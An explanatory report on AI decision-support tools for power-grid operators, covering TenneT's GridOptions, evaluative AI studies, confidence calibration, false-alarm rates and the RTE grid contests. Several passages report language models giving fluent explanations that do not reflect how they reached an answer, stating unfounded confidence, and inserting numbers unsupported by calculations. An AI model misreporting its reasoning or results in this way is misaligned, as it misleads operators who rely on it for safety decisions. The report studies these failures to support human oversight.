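The GridOptions tool suggests plans that change connections inside substations. The lines entering a substation connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler can join two busbars or separate them. Opening the coupler changes the paths that power can take, which may relieve an overloaded line at almost no cost. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch grid where the number of solar parks is growing.

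The software builds its plans for the next day in five steps:

1. It calculates the flows for every permitted combination of substation settings at each time step, both with everything in service and after each single failure. It uses a fast approximation and excludes any combination in which one failure would cut off part of the grid.
2. It keeps the combinations that stay within limits for the longest periods.
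3. It links them into plans for the whole day. Each plan has a cost that adds up line loading, the number of switching actions and the number of open couplers, among other things. The software gives these different weights, finds the cheapest plans, and repeats the search with new weights. A heavy weight on switching, for instance, produces plans with few actions but higher loading.
4. It groups the plans by the substations they use and picks the best few from each group, which leaves about 20 to 30.
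5. It recalculates the flows for these plans with the full simulator that operators already use.

The grouping in step 4 helps when something is wrong with a plan. Without it, the 20 cheapest plans might all open the same coupler, and none of them would work if that coupler was stuck.

The operator examines the overloads before seeing any of these plans. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) breaks the operator's work into 20 steps. The operator chooses the day and the version of the data, then looks at a table for the default plan, in which every coupler stays closed. The operator finds the hours with overloads and opens a second table to see which lines or transformers are affected and how badly.

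The operator adds the tool's plans to the table only after that. For each time step, the table shows a plan's highest loading with and without a failure, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above the warning thresholds. The operator then opens the detailed loadings for a promising plan and finally a drawing of the switches to change. Some operators skip the drawing because they already know the switching.

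With this order, operators understand the problem before they see a remedy, unlike those pilots in Layton and colleagues' experiment who saw a suggested route at the start. But everything operators see afterwards depends on the data chosen at the beginning, so if those data are wrong, the default plan and all the alternatives are wrong too.

In the first deployment at TenneT, the tool tested a fixed shortlist of plans against each day's forecast, and the developers revised the list with operators about once a month. Searching for new plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to understand a set of unfamiliar plans each evening. The shortlist was less varied than the plans a daily search would produce, but operators can check a familiar plan faster. Even simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%.

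Another way to save operators' time is to remove plans they would never use. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed switching plans to operators and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why. The researchers then turned the answers into rules for the software. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents TenneT's newer planning methods, which likewise aim to minimize the number of switching actions as well as the worst loading after a failure.

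### The case for evidence without a recommendation

GridOptions' designers call it a form of "evaluative AI", a term from *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023). Miller argues that most AI tools recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. The person using such a tool has to judge both the situation and the tool, and gets little help considering other answers.

Experts tend instead to think of a likely answer from experience and then look for evidence for or against it, much as the US grid operators described earlier think of one action and test it. Miller therefore proposes that a tool should help people narrow down the options, let them choose which to examine, and show the evidence for and against each. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one explanation did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every explanation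 did not do much better. The best trainees quickly chose an explanation and then looked for evidence against it.

Miller recommends showing options and evidence for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore. This will probably take more mental effort than following a recommendation, and people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence.

GridOptions only partly fits this description. It shows the advantages and drawbacks of several plans, but only plans the software has prepared. Operators could not test their own ideas in the first version's dashboard, and the developers list interactive calculations as a future extension.

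#### Do people decide better with evidence?

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of presenting AI advice to 302 members of the public, who classified 12 houses as low, medium or high in price. The AI was wrong about six of the houses. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence behind it, another saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw evidence for and against all three price levels.

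| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden answer | Evidence for and against every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People who saw evidence for every answer agreed with wrong answers about 21 percentage points less often than people who saw a recommendation, and took no longer. But they also disagreed with right answers about 7 points more often, which matters when the AI is usually right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 1,000 pieces of advice would include 50 wrong ones and 950 right ones. With evidence instead of a recommendation, people would reject about ten more of the wrong ones but also about 63 more of the right ones.

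On these figures, the change would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Advice to shut down a power station could easily meet that test, while advice to start one might not. The calculation is rough because people might trust an AI more if it were wrong less than half the time.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. 375 people estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. Some could click buttons to see the evidence for and against. Their estimates were no better than those of people with a recommendation or no AI, and they took about 52 seconds per estimate instead of 41. Only 63% opened the evidence on both sides every time.

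The results may differ partly because Le and colleagues showed the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz let participants choose whether to open it. The tasks and the kinds of evidence also differed, and Kornowicz measured the quality of people's estimates rather than how often they accepted wrong advice. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided, those without AI mentioned about three of a stranger's characteristics on average, while those who could open the evidence mentioned 1.6. People with the AI may have examined the facts less themselves, even though it gave no recommendation.

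*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why overall accuracy can be misleading. In the study, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw only a recommendation took 29 seconds on average, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present. This effect was largest when the AI also explained its recommendation.

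As a hypothetical example of a change of that size, suppose a person at first accepts 12% of false themes and misses 20% of true ones, and afterward accepts 20% of false themes and misses 12% of true ones. If half of the themes are true, accuracy is 84% both times. In a control room, however, the extra false acceptances might lead an operator to shut down a power station that the city needs.

All three experiments used members of the public, who had no colleagues to ask or instruments to check. The results suggest that removing the recommendation can make people less ready to accept wrong advice, but they do not show that it reliably improves decisions. A grid company should therefore test evaluative AI on its own operators before adopting it.

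### Why explanations often fail to expose errors

An explanation often uses the same data as the advice, so it repeats the same mistake. In the study by Le and colleagues, the evidence for one house clearly favoured the wrong price, and everyone in a follow-up group that saw evidence for every price chose the wrong one. Similarly, if line C is out of service but an AI tool's old record shows it as available, the tool could explain that a power station is unnecessary because "three lines have ample capacity". The explanation would fit the advice because both rely on the old record.

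People may also read an explanation as a sign of quality without checking it. Miller cites experiments in which explanations made people overconfident, even when the explanations contained no useful information.

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations can help when they let a person verify the answer. A person can easily check a path drawn through a maze, for example, even if finding one is hard. If an explanation only describes which factors influenced the AI, the person has to solve the problem again to check the answer.

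Making a check easier can also make it worthwhile. In the earlier example, a check cost $100 and saved an average of $40. If a better display reduced the cost to $5 of the operator's time and the check still found as many errors, the operator should check. Designers should therefore compare the time it takes to confirm or disprove the advice using the explanation with the time it takes to redo the study.

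#### Explanations from language models

A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Its explanation may also not reflect how it reached the answer, so an operator cannot check the advice just by judging whether the explanation seems sensible.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) gives some evidence that an AI's written reasons can weaken experts' advantage in avoiding its errors. It compared tutors with the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without explanation, tutors also answered wrongly 66% of the time, and the public about 76%. When the AI added written reasons, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Highlighting the relevant passages, by contrast, did not noticeably increase people's tendency to follow wrong answers.

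Links to sources may help operators catch errors more than reasons do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the language model listed its sources. A grid tool could link each statement about a power line to that line's entry in the outage log, so the operator could read the original in a few seconds.

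Numbers in the AI's advice should come directly from calculations. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a prototype for the Greek grid in which the language model chooses the calculations, but separate software inserts every number from their results. Without that software, the calculations supported the numbers in only 39% of the model's answers. The software prevents invented numbers, but a correct calculation that starts from the wrong line status still produces a wrong number.

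### Which display reveals that a line is out of service?

In the three-line example, suppose the AI tool's data still show line C in service. At 15:00, the tool compares three options for the 19:00 peak: shut down a city power station that is now supplying 30 MW, change nothing, or start the second, smaller station.

The tool assumes that two lines would remain after a failure, but only one would. Each line's limit is 100 MW.

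| Option | Peak flow into the city | Worst loading after one failure, according to the AI | True worst loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the running station | 150 MW | 75% | 150% |
| Change nothing | 120 MW | 60% | 120% |
| Start the second station | 90 MW | 45% | 90% |

The tool recommends the first option because it is the cheapest and appears safe. Only the third is actually safe.

A command to shut down the station contains no clue to the mistake. Repeating the study wouldn't reveal it either, because the same record of line C would again give 75%. A diagnosis, such as "No overload tonight, even if one line fails", is slightly better. An operator who remembers that C is out can work out that another failure would leave one line carrying 120 MW, and will see that the diagnosis is wrong.

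Ranked options could make the operator even less likely to catch the error. The operator sees three figures that look safe, but each is exactly half the true value, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The operator may still feel that the comparison was a thorough check. Evidence for and against each option has the same weakness if it covers only consequences, such as the money saved and the reserve power lost.

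The quickest way to reveal the error is to show the AI's picture of the grid's present state next to the meter readings. The lines are carrying 80 MW into the city at 15:00. If three lines were sharing that load, each would carry about 27 MW.

| Line | Flow now, according to the AI | Meter reading now |
|---|---|---|
| A | 27 MW | 40 MW |
| B | 27 MW | 40 MW |
| C | 27 MW | 0 MW |

An operator can see within seconds that line C is carrying no power, then call the crew to confirm that it is out of service. The check works because the flow meters do not depend on the record of C's breakers. On a large grid, the software would have to show only the biggest differences near the affected lines, since nobody could compare thousands of readings by eye.

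This comparison would miss a line that is in service now but due to go out at 18:00. To cover that case, the tool could repeat its study with each nearby line removed and list the outages that would reverse its advice, such as "Unsafe if line A, B or C is out this evening." The operator would then know which lines to look up in the outage schedule.

Both additions would work with any of the four displays, including a command. For errors of this kind, showing the data behind the advice next to an independent source therefore matters more than whether the tool names an action. This conclusion follows from the arithmetic of the example, and no experiment described here compared these displays in tests with grid operators.

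### Asking for the operator's judgement first

The AI can also hold back its advice until the operator has made a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with other ways of making people think before they accept advice, such as a waiting period and a button to request the AI's answer. According to Miller, these methods slightly reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice. They did not significantly improve performance overall, and participants liked them least.

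Later studies suggest that deciding before seeing the AI's answer can protect people from wrong advice but also make them reject good advice. Le and colleagues report that people who see the AI's answer first decide faster and feel more confident, but are also more likely to stick with that answer. They also cite studies in which radiologists who had already made their own judgement were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

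A grid operator wouldn't have time to make a full judgement before every recommendation, but could enter one number. Before showing its advice about the city station, the tool could display the question, "What is the worst loading you expect tonight if one line fails?" An operator who knows that line C is out would answer 120%. The tool's figure if nothing is changed is 60%, and the difference would give the operator a reason to investigate.

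This would not help an operator who had forgotten about line C, because the two figures would match. The question would also become a nuisance if it appeared many times a shift, and operators might start typing any number to reach the advice. It is probably best to ask it only before advice that could do serious harm, such as shutting down a power station, and to leave it out when there is little time.

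### How many options fit the time available?

TenneT's designers have proposed changing the number of plans the AI shows as an event approaches (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*). They base the proposal on two sessions in which operators in the company's control room explained their thinking aloud. Forecasts are less certain a day ahead, but operators have more time to explore options.

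For next-day planning, the tool would offer groups of plans for different weather forecasts, and the operator could ask whether a plan for one forecast would also work under another. Later, when the forecast is clearer, the operator and the tool would develop a sequence of measures to take if congestion gets worse. After an unexpected failure in real time, the operator would limit the search to one region and a few minutes of computing, then adopt a single plan.

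The proposal agrees with the icing experiment, in which commands made most sense when pilots had to act at once. But Koster and colleagues present a design and have not shown that it helps operators catch errors. The design also gives operators the fewest alternatives when they have the least time to check, so a single real-time plan would especially need the meter readings beside it. Studying a plan the day before can also help, because operators then have less to check when they need it.

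## How should the AI show how sure it is?

An operator who can't check every recommendation needs to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. An AI tool can help by showing its confidence as a number, a colour or a warning. Operators will then check less when the displayed confidence is high, so a figure that is too high may be worse than no figure.

### Calibration, and what an average hides

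Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the advice is right. If a tool attaches "90%" to 300 recommendations and 270 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. A company can test this by grouping past advice by stated confidence and counting how often each group was right. The invented figures below cover 1,000 recommendations.

| Stated confidence | Right, all advice | Right, ordinary grid states | Right, unusual grid states |
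|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 of 100 (70%) | 62 of 80 (78%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 90% | 270 of 300 (90%) | 260 of 280 (93%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| 98% | 588 of 600 (98%) | 576 of 580 (99%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

This tool is perfectly calibrated across all its advice. But when the grid is in an unusual state, for example with several lines out during a storm, the tool is right only half the time, and even the recommendations it marks "98%" are right only 60% of the time. The 60 recommendations made in unusual states contain 30 of the tool's 72 errors. They hardly affect the average because they are only 6% of the total, but they come when an operator is most likely to want advice.

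A company can find this problem only if it also sorts the advice by the state of the grid, but rare states provide few cases. If 12 of 20 recommendations were right, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. To narrow that range, the company would have to simulate many more unusual evenings, and the simulations may omit the conditions that make real evenings unusual.

To be useful, a confidence figure has to fall when an error is more likely. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A tool that is right 98% of the time could display "98%" beside every recommendation and be perfectly calibrated, but the operator would not know which 2% to check.

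### Doubts about the data, the forecast and the model

Suppose the tool advises the operator to start the city power station before this evening's peak. The advice could be wrong because the tool has the wrong status for line C, because demand at 19:00 differs from the forecast, or because the tool has not encountered a grid in this condition before. A single percentage combines these doubts, although each calls for a different response. The operator can check the status of line C by calling the crew, and can leave a margin for error in the demand forecast. If the grid's condition is new to the tool, the operator should analyse the evening peak without it.

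Engineers call two of these doubts *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the environment, such as the variability of wind and demand, and more information will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the current situation. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies this distinction to AI that controls local electricity networks, and criticises the standard versions of such AI for measuring neither kind.

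AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure*, software from an open-source project that includes RTE and TenneT, estimates the two separately. One program forecasts every load and generator an hour ahead, and a second learns from past forecasts how large the errors tend to be. To measure unfamiliarity, a neural network learns to imitate the AI that recommends actions. It gives each possible action a score that grows with the evidence from similar training cases. The unfamiliarity *u* is

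*u* = *K* / *S*

where *K* is the number of possible actions and *S* is the sum of their scores. With ten actions and no evidence, each score is 1, so *u* is 10/10 = 1, the maximum. If similar cases have raised the sum to 100, *u* is 0.1.

Neither measure would expose a wrong record of line C. If C is wrongly recorded as in service, the tool's inputs describe a familiar grid and an ordinary forecast, so both uncertainties are low even though the advice is wrong. *Risk and Anomaly Identification* describes a similar problem, in which an attacker injects false measurements that SCADA's usual checks do not detect. Doubts about the data therefore need their own display, such as the confirmation times described earlier.

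The forecast can also leave out important events. Mussi and colleagues list storms, fires, protests and major events such as the Olympics among the outside causes of uncertainty. An error estimate based on ordinary evenings will be too small on the evening of an Olympic final.

### Do people make better decisions when they can see the confidence?

The best evidence comes from a later experiment with an icing aid similar to the one that led pilots into stalls when it was wrong. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator. They told half of the pilots only how reliable the aid was overall, and showed the other half a continually updated display of its confidence.

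Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. These results support showing confidence case by case rather than printing an average in the manual. A similar display may be less effective for grid operators, because a pilot can feel within moments whether the response to ice is working, while an operator who starts a power station at 15:30 won't see the result until the evening.

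#### Graded warnings

A graded warning has several levels, such as amber for a possible problem and red for a probable one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded warnings in 1988. People did a tracking task while deciding whether four displayed numbers indicated a "signal", and a simulated monitor told them how likely a signal was. The researchers found that such monitors can improve performance on both tasks, and that showing the likelihood can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load.

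On-off alarms often produce many false alarms, and operators then either ignore them all, which is unsafe, or verify them all, which takes too long. Wiczorek and Manzey compared these alarms with graded ones while people did two tasks at once, sometimes with a way to verify each alarm. According to Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, earlier experiments found that three levels worked better than an on-off alarm with a low threshold. People responded differently to each level and were better at telling true alarms from false ones. Zirk and colleagues also tested four levels, partly because they were concerned that people would treat the two lower levels alike and the two upper levels alike, as if the alarm were on-off.

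Grading looks promising, but it doesn't make up for a warning system that gives too many false alarms. Colcombe ran four experiments with a cockpit display that warned of nearby aircraft. When the display gave more false alarms, people did worse at a tracking task and a memory task, and adding a third level of warning did not offset this.

#### Confidence from a language model

A language model can write "I am 95% sure" the same way it writes any other sentence, so the number may not come from a calculation or from the tool's track record. A company should treat these numbers as untested until it has compared hundreds of them with outcomes.

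When a tool overstates its confidence, useful checks look like a waste of time. In the earlier example, wrong advice to start the city station wasted $5,000, and a $100 check that found 80% of errors was not worth making at an error rate of 1%. If the tool displays 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, the operator skips a $100 check that would have saved $400 on average. If it displays too little confidence, operators spend time on checks they don't need.

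Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people must also readjust their trust when a system's performance fluctuates or conflicts with other sources. This is particularly difficult with language models, because a supplier can replace the model overnight. The new version may display the same "95%" but have a different error rate, which would make an operator's experience with the old version misleading. A company should repeat the calibration test before each update reaches the control room.

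None of the experiments with pilots or graded alarms used a language model, so it is uncertain how far their results apply to confidence expressed in fluent sentences.

### Why most low-confidence flags are false alarms

A tool could mark doubtful advice with a low-confidence flag. Suppose 2% of its advice is wrong, and the flag catches 90% of the errors but also marks 10% of the sound advice. In 1,000 recommendations, 20 are wrong and 980 are sound. The flag marks 18 of the wrong ones and 98 of the sound ones, so only 18 of 116 flags, or about 15%, are true. In general, the share of flags that are true is

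*b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the share of advice that is wrong, *s* the share of errors the flag catches, and *f* the share of sound advice it marks by mistake.

The flag is still very informative. Flagged advice has a 15% chance of being wrong, compared with 2% for all advice and 0.2% (2 of 884) for advice without a flag. For advice to start the city station, a check now saves about $620 if there is a flag and $9 if there isn't, so the operator should check only flagged advice. A mistake in advice to shut a station down would cost $200,000, so a check saves about $360 even without a flag, and the operator should always make it.

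Operators will notice that about five of every six flags are false. If the developers improve the tool until only 1% of its advice is wrong, the share of true flags drops to about 8%. For half of the flags to be true at the original error rate, no more than 1.8% of sound advice could be flagged by mistake. A supplier who advertises only that a flag "catches 90% of errors" has not told operators what share of its flags are true.

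#### What false alarms do to trust

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured how false alarms and misses affect people who are busy with another task. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a target while watching for failures, in which a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. A failure occurred in 40 of the 80 test trials. One group had no alarm, and a second had a voice alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers had told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

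| | No aid | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Agreed with the alarm when it was right to sound | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreed with the alarm when it was wrong | – | – | 35% | 5% |

Students who got many false alarms did worse on the gauge than students with no alarm and students whose alarm missed most failures. They also followed the target less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, even in trials when the alarm stayed quiet. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but the false alarms had apparently made them distrust it even when it was quiet.

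If low-confidence flags have the same effect, operators who see too many false ones may take the flags less seriously and spend time checking unflagged advice. In the experiment, 56% of the alarms were true, compared with 15% of the flags in the example, so the problem could be worse at a grid desk. But the students had to judge a new alarm every minute or less, and each group had only about eight people.

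The last column of the table is more encouraging. Students who expected misses and constantly encountered them caught 95%, but this does not suggest that they would catch a rare one.

People may also keep using an aid when they would do better without it, as the pilots in the first icing experiment seem to have done. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold for this at about 75% reliability, below which an aid may be worse than none.

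#### Splitting the flags into two levels

Grading the flags can separate those that are nearly always worth checking from the rest. For example, a stricter test might mark 20 of the 116 flags red and leave the others amber.

| Level | Wrong advice | Sound advice | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| Amber | 6 | 90 | 6% |
| No flag | 2 | 882 | 0.2% |

At five minutes per check, an operator would need 83 hours to check all 1,000 recommendations, almost ten hours to check every flag, and 1 hour 40 minutes to check only the red ones. Most red flags mark real errors, so operators have a reason to keep taking them seriously. They could check amber advice when a mistake would do a lot of damage. These figures are invented, and a real tool may not separate its errors from its correct advice this well.

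### The power network contests

The French grid company RTE runs a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which AI programs operate a simulated grid. In the 2021 contest, the programs also had to warn a human operator before they failed. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results.

There were about 100 participants. Their agents ran part of a standard test grid through 24 separate weeks, acting every five minutes. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. An agent failed as soon as any customers lost power.

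The operator was also simulated, as an "attention budget" with a maximum of 3. Each alarm used 1, and the budget recovered by 1.5 a day. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in a row but then had to wait 16 hours to send another, a far stricter limit than the benchmarks for ordinary alarms.

An alarm had to name one of three areas of the grid, and it counted only if the agent sent it between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. Later than that, an operator would have no time to study the problem. The ideal was 35 minutes. An agent that got through the week scored 100 for its alarms, and one that failed without a valid alarm scored −200. With a valid alarm, the score was

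100 × (1 − (*g*/25)²) × *F*

where *g* is the number of minutes between the alarm and the ideal time, and *F* is 1 for the right area and about 0.67 for a wrong one. Marot and colleagues print the formula without the square, but all the scores they list fit the squared version. An alarm 20 minutes before the failure, for example, has *g* = 15 and scores 64 for the right area or 43 for a wrong one. Alarms made up 30% of the final score and the cost of running the grid made up 70%.

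The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Judging by the scores, only one of these nine alarms named the right area, fewer than the three expected from guessing. Some of the good timing was luck, because an agent had used up its budget and could not send the later alarm it probably would have sent. Marot and colleagues conclude that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

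The winner used its alarm budget more carefully than the runner-up. It searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily, and had too little budget for an alarm 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

The organisers also tested simple alarm rules on two agents of their own. A rule that warned of an overload while a line was out gave valid alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios for an agent that never acted, but in only 10 for an agent that tried to fix problems. Adding an N-1 simulation raised these figures to 21 and 13. A capable agent solves the obvious problems that defeat a passive one, and fails for complicated reasons that a simple rule does not detect. Improving a tool may therefore make its remaining failures harder to predict.

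#### What has followed

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the contests, describes how the 2022 edition moved to a grid with 40% renewable energy and the 2023 edition returned to warnings. In 2023, an agent had to give an alert if it expected that it could not cope with the loss of a particular line in the next hour. This is closer to the N-1 rule, and an operator can see from the alert which failure to prepare for.

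Grid2Op, the contest's software, includes a default set of rewards for training such an agent.

| After the opponent disconnects a line | Agent had given an alert | Agent had not |
|---|---|---|
| The grid survives the next hour | −1 | +1 |
| The grid fails within the hour | +2 | −10 |

These rewards determine how sure the agent should be before it gives an alert. If the chance of failure is *p*, an alert earns 3*p* − 1 on average and silence earns 1 − 11*p*, so the alert is better when *p* is above 1/7, or about 14%. An agent that maximizes these rewards will give some alerts with only about a one in seven chance of being true. A grid company has to decide how sure its own tool should be before it gives an alert, based on how much harm a missed warning does and how much time a false one takes.

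Artelys won the 2023 contest for AI agents that run a power network because its agent was better at giving warnings. According to the company's own account, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), its agent scored 61.13 for warnings and the runner-up scored 48.97. The runner-up was slightly better at running the grid (61.93 against 61.52) and wasted less renewable energy. Artelys thinks the design of the operator's display is probably the most crucial problem still to solve.

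Researchers have since tried to predict failures from the state of the grid. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) analyses about 40,000 failures by three agents and reports 87% accuracy in predicting whether failure is imminent, up to 25 minutes ahead. Because failures are rare, a program with similar accuracy could still give many false warnings. If it made a prediction every five minutes and wrongly predicted failure at 13% of safe moments, it would give about 37 false warnings a day.

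To reduce false warnings, AINETUS checks its predictions by simulation. When its rules predict that the agent would fail after the loss of a line, the software simulates the loss and displays a warning only if the simulated grid also fails. LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists the project at the early "sandbox" stage, and Bessa's *AINETUS* (2026) gives a release schedule up to March 2027. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the European research project behind AINETUS, describes 62 performance measures and the project's plans to assess operators' trust and workload.

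The contests show that developers can train an agent to predict some of its own failures. But nobody responded to the agents' alarms, so the contests can't show whether a real operator would have understood them or prevented a blackout in 35 minutes.

### Percentages, words, ranges or conditions?

In the case where the tool's data wrongly show line C in service, the tool recommends shutting down a city power station. The table shows five ways the tool could express its confidence, assuming the 150 MW forecast could be wrong by 10 MW either way.

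| Form | What the operator sees | Does it help expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Confidence: 96%" | No |
| Verbal level | "High confidence" | No |
| Range | "Worst loading after one failure: 70% to 80%" | No; the true range is 140% to 160% |
| Condition | "Valid only if lines A, B and C are in service" | Yes, if the operator knows or looks up the status of C |
| Withheld advice | "No recommendation: line C status unconfirmed" | Yes, but only if the tool detects the doubt |

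A percentage is precise and easy to test against outcomes, but the operator cannot tell from it what to check. It can also be ambiguous, since "96%" might be the chance that the grid stays within limits or the chance that the recommended action is the cheapest safe one. The display therefore has to show which event the percentage refers to.

Words such as "high" and "low" are quicker to read than numbers, but two operators may take "fairly confident" to mean different things. A company can prevent this by stating how often recommendations at each level have been wrong, for example "Low: about one in seven such recommendations has been wrong." Two or three levels are probably enough, given Zirk and colleagues' concern that people merge levels.

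Ranges work best for doubts about the forecast, because they show whether the doubt affects the decision. Suppose the operator knows that C is out and expects a peak of 110 to 130 MW. After another failure, one line with a limit of 100 MW would have to carry that whole load. Every value in the range exceeds that limit, so the operator should act without waiting for a better forecast. Starting the second station would bring the range down to 80 to 100 MW, which is within the limit but leaves no margin at the top.

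Conditions are the only form in the table that helps operators catch an error the tool has not detected. They give the operator a specific fact to check instead of a vague doubt, and an operator who already knows that C is out can reject the advice at once. But operators would ignore a long list, so the tool should show only the conditions that would reverse its advice. Another limitation is that the tool can list only conditions its developers thought to test.

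The wording needs testing as well. AINETUS translates its failure rules into English sentences. In one published example, the rule predicts failure when the agent's unfamiliarity is *at least* 0.79, but the sentence reads *at most* 0.79. An operator who relied on that sentence would be reassured when the agent was likely to fail.

No experiment described here compared all five ways of showing uncertainty, and none tested them on grid operators. The arguments support stating a condition when the data are in doubt, giving a range for forecasts, and warning operators plainly when the grid is unlike anything in the tool's training. Disagreement between two models can also indicate doubt (see the next section).

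#### When should the tool withhold its advice?

If the tool withheld all 116 flagged recommendations, only two of the remaining 884 would be wrong, and its accuracy would rise from 98% to 99.8%. But operators would lose 98 sound recommendations and have to make 116 decisions without help, many of them probably in difficult conditions. They would also see so few errors that they might stop looking for them.

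Withholding only the 20 red recommendations would remove 12 errors, but also eight sound recommendations. This seems a better trade-off, especially for actions that could do serious harm. It also keeps a poor first suggestion from influencing operators.

The tool must always tell operators when it is withholding advice, because they may otherwise take its silence to mean that the system is safe, as FirstEnergy's operators did. The message should give the reason and the deadline for a decision, such as "No recommendation for 19:00. Line C status unconfirmed. Decide by 15:30."

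The tool should also keep showing any danger it has found. If it detects a possible overload but its confidence in the remedy is low, it can withhold the remedy and still display the overload. Hiding both would keep the operator from following a wrong remedy but could also make them miss the overload. The message also has to arrive early enough for the operator to do the study by hand, which takes longer than checking a recommendation.

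## When should a second source contradict the AI, and how should the operator hear it?

A confidence display usually can't reveal an error that the AI tool has not detected, such as a wrong status for line C. The operator then needs dissent, a signal from a second source that contradicts the advice. That source could be a power-flow run, which calculates how power would move through the grid after an action. It could also be a second AI model, an AI instructed to argue against the advice, or a colleague.

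### What can each source catch?

The table applies the four sources to the errors in the three-line example.

| Error | Power-flow run | Second AI model | AI told to argue the opposite | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action (start a distant power station) | Yes | Yes, unless it makes the same mistake | Only if it names a flaw the operator can check | Yes, given time to study the plan |
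| Wrong diagnosis (real flow blamed on a faulty meter) | Yes, if it uses the neighbouring meters | Yes, unless it makes the same mistake | Only if it names a flaw the operator can check | Yes, after comparing the readings |
| Missing warning | Yes, if it runs on a schedule | Yes, if it runs on a schedule | No, because there is no advice to oppose | Yes, if the colleague has studied the evening |
| Stale data (line C recorded as in service) | No, if it uses the same record | No, if it uses the same record | It can raise the question but not answer it | Yes, if the colleague knows about the outage |
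| Sound action, false explanation | Yes, if the operator looks at the voltages | Yes, unless it makes the same mistake | Only if it names a flaw the operator can check | Yes, if the colleague asks for the reason |

A power-flow run is the best check on a proposed action because its result does not depend on how the AI reached its recommendation. But if the run starts from the same record the AI used, it can't reveal that the record has the wrong status for line C.

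A check of the starting state therefore needs its own data, such as flow meter readings or the crew's report. A check for missing warnings has to run whether or not the AI has given advice. For example, a program could study the evening peak every hour and compare its result with the AI's.

A second AI model should answer before it receives the first model's answer. Al-Refai and colleagues warn that minor errors in one AI agent's output can spread to other agents that use that output.

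### How much does a second model reveal?

Suppose two models are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so the second model is right in 95% of the cases where the first is wrong. But models often find the same cases difficult. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for the chance that both are wrong:

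*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

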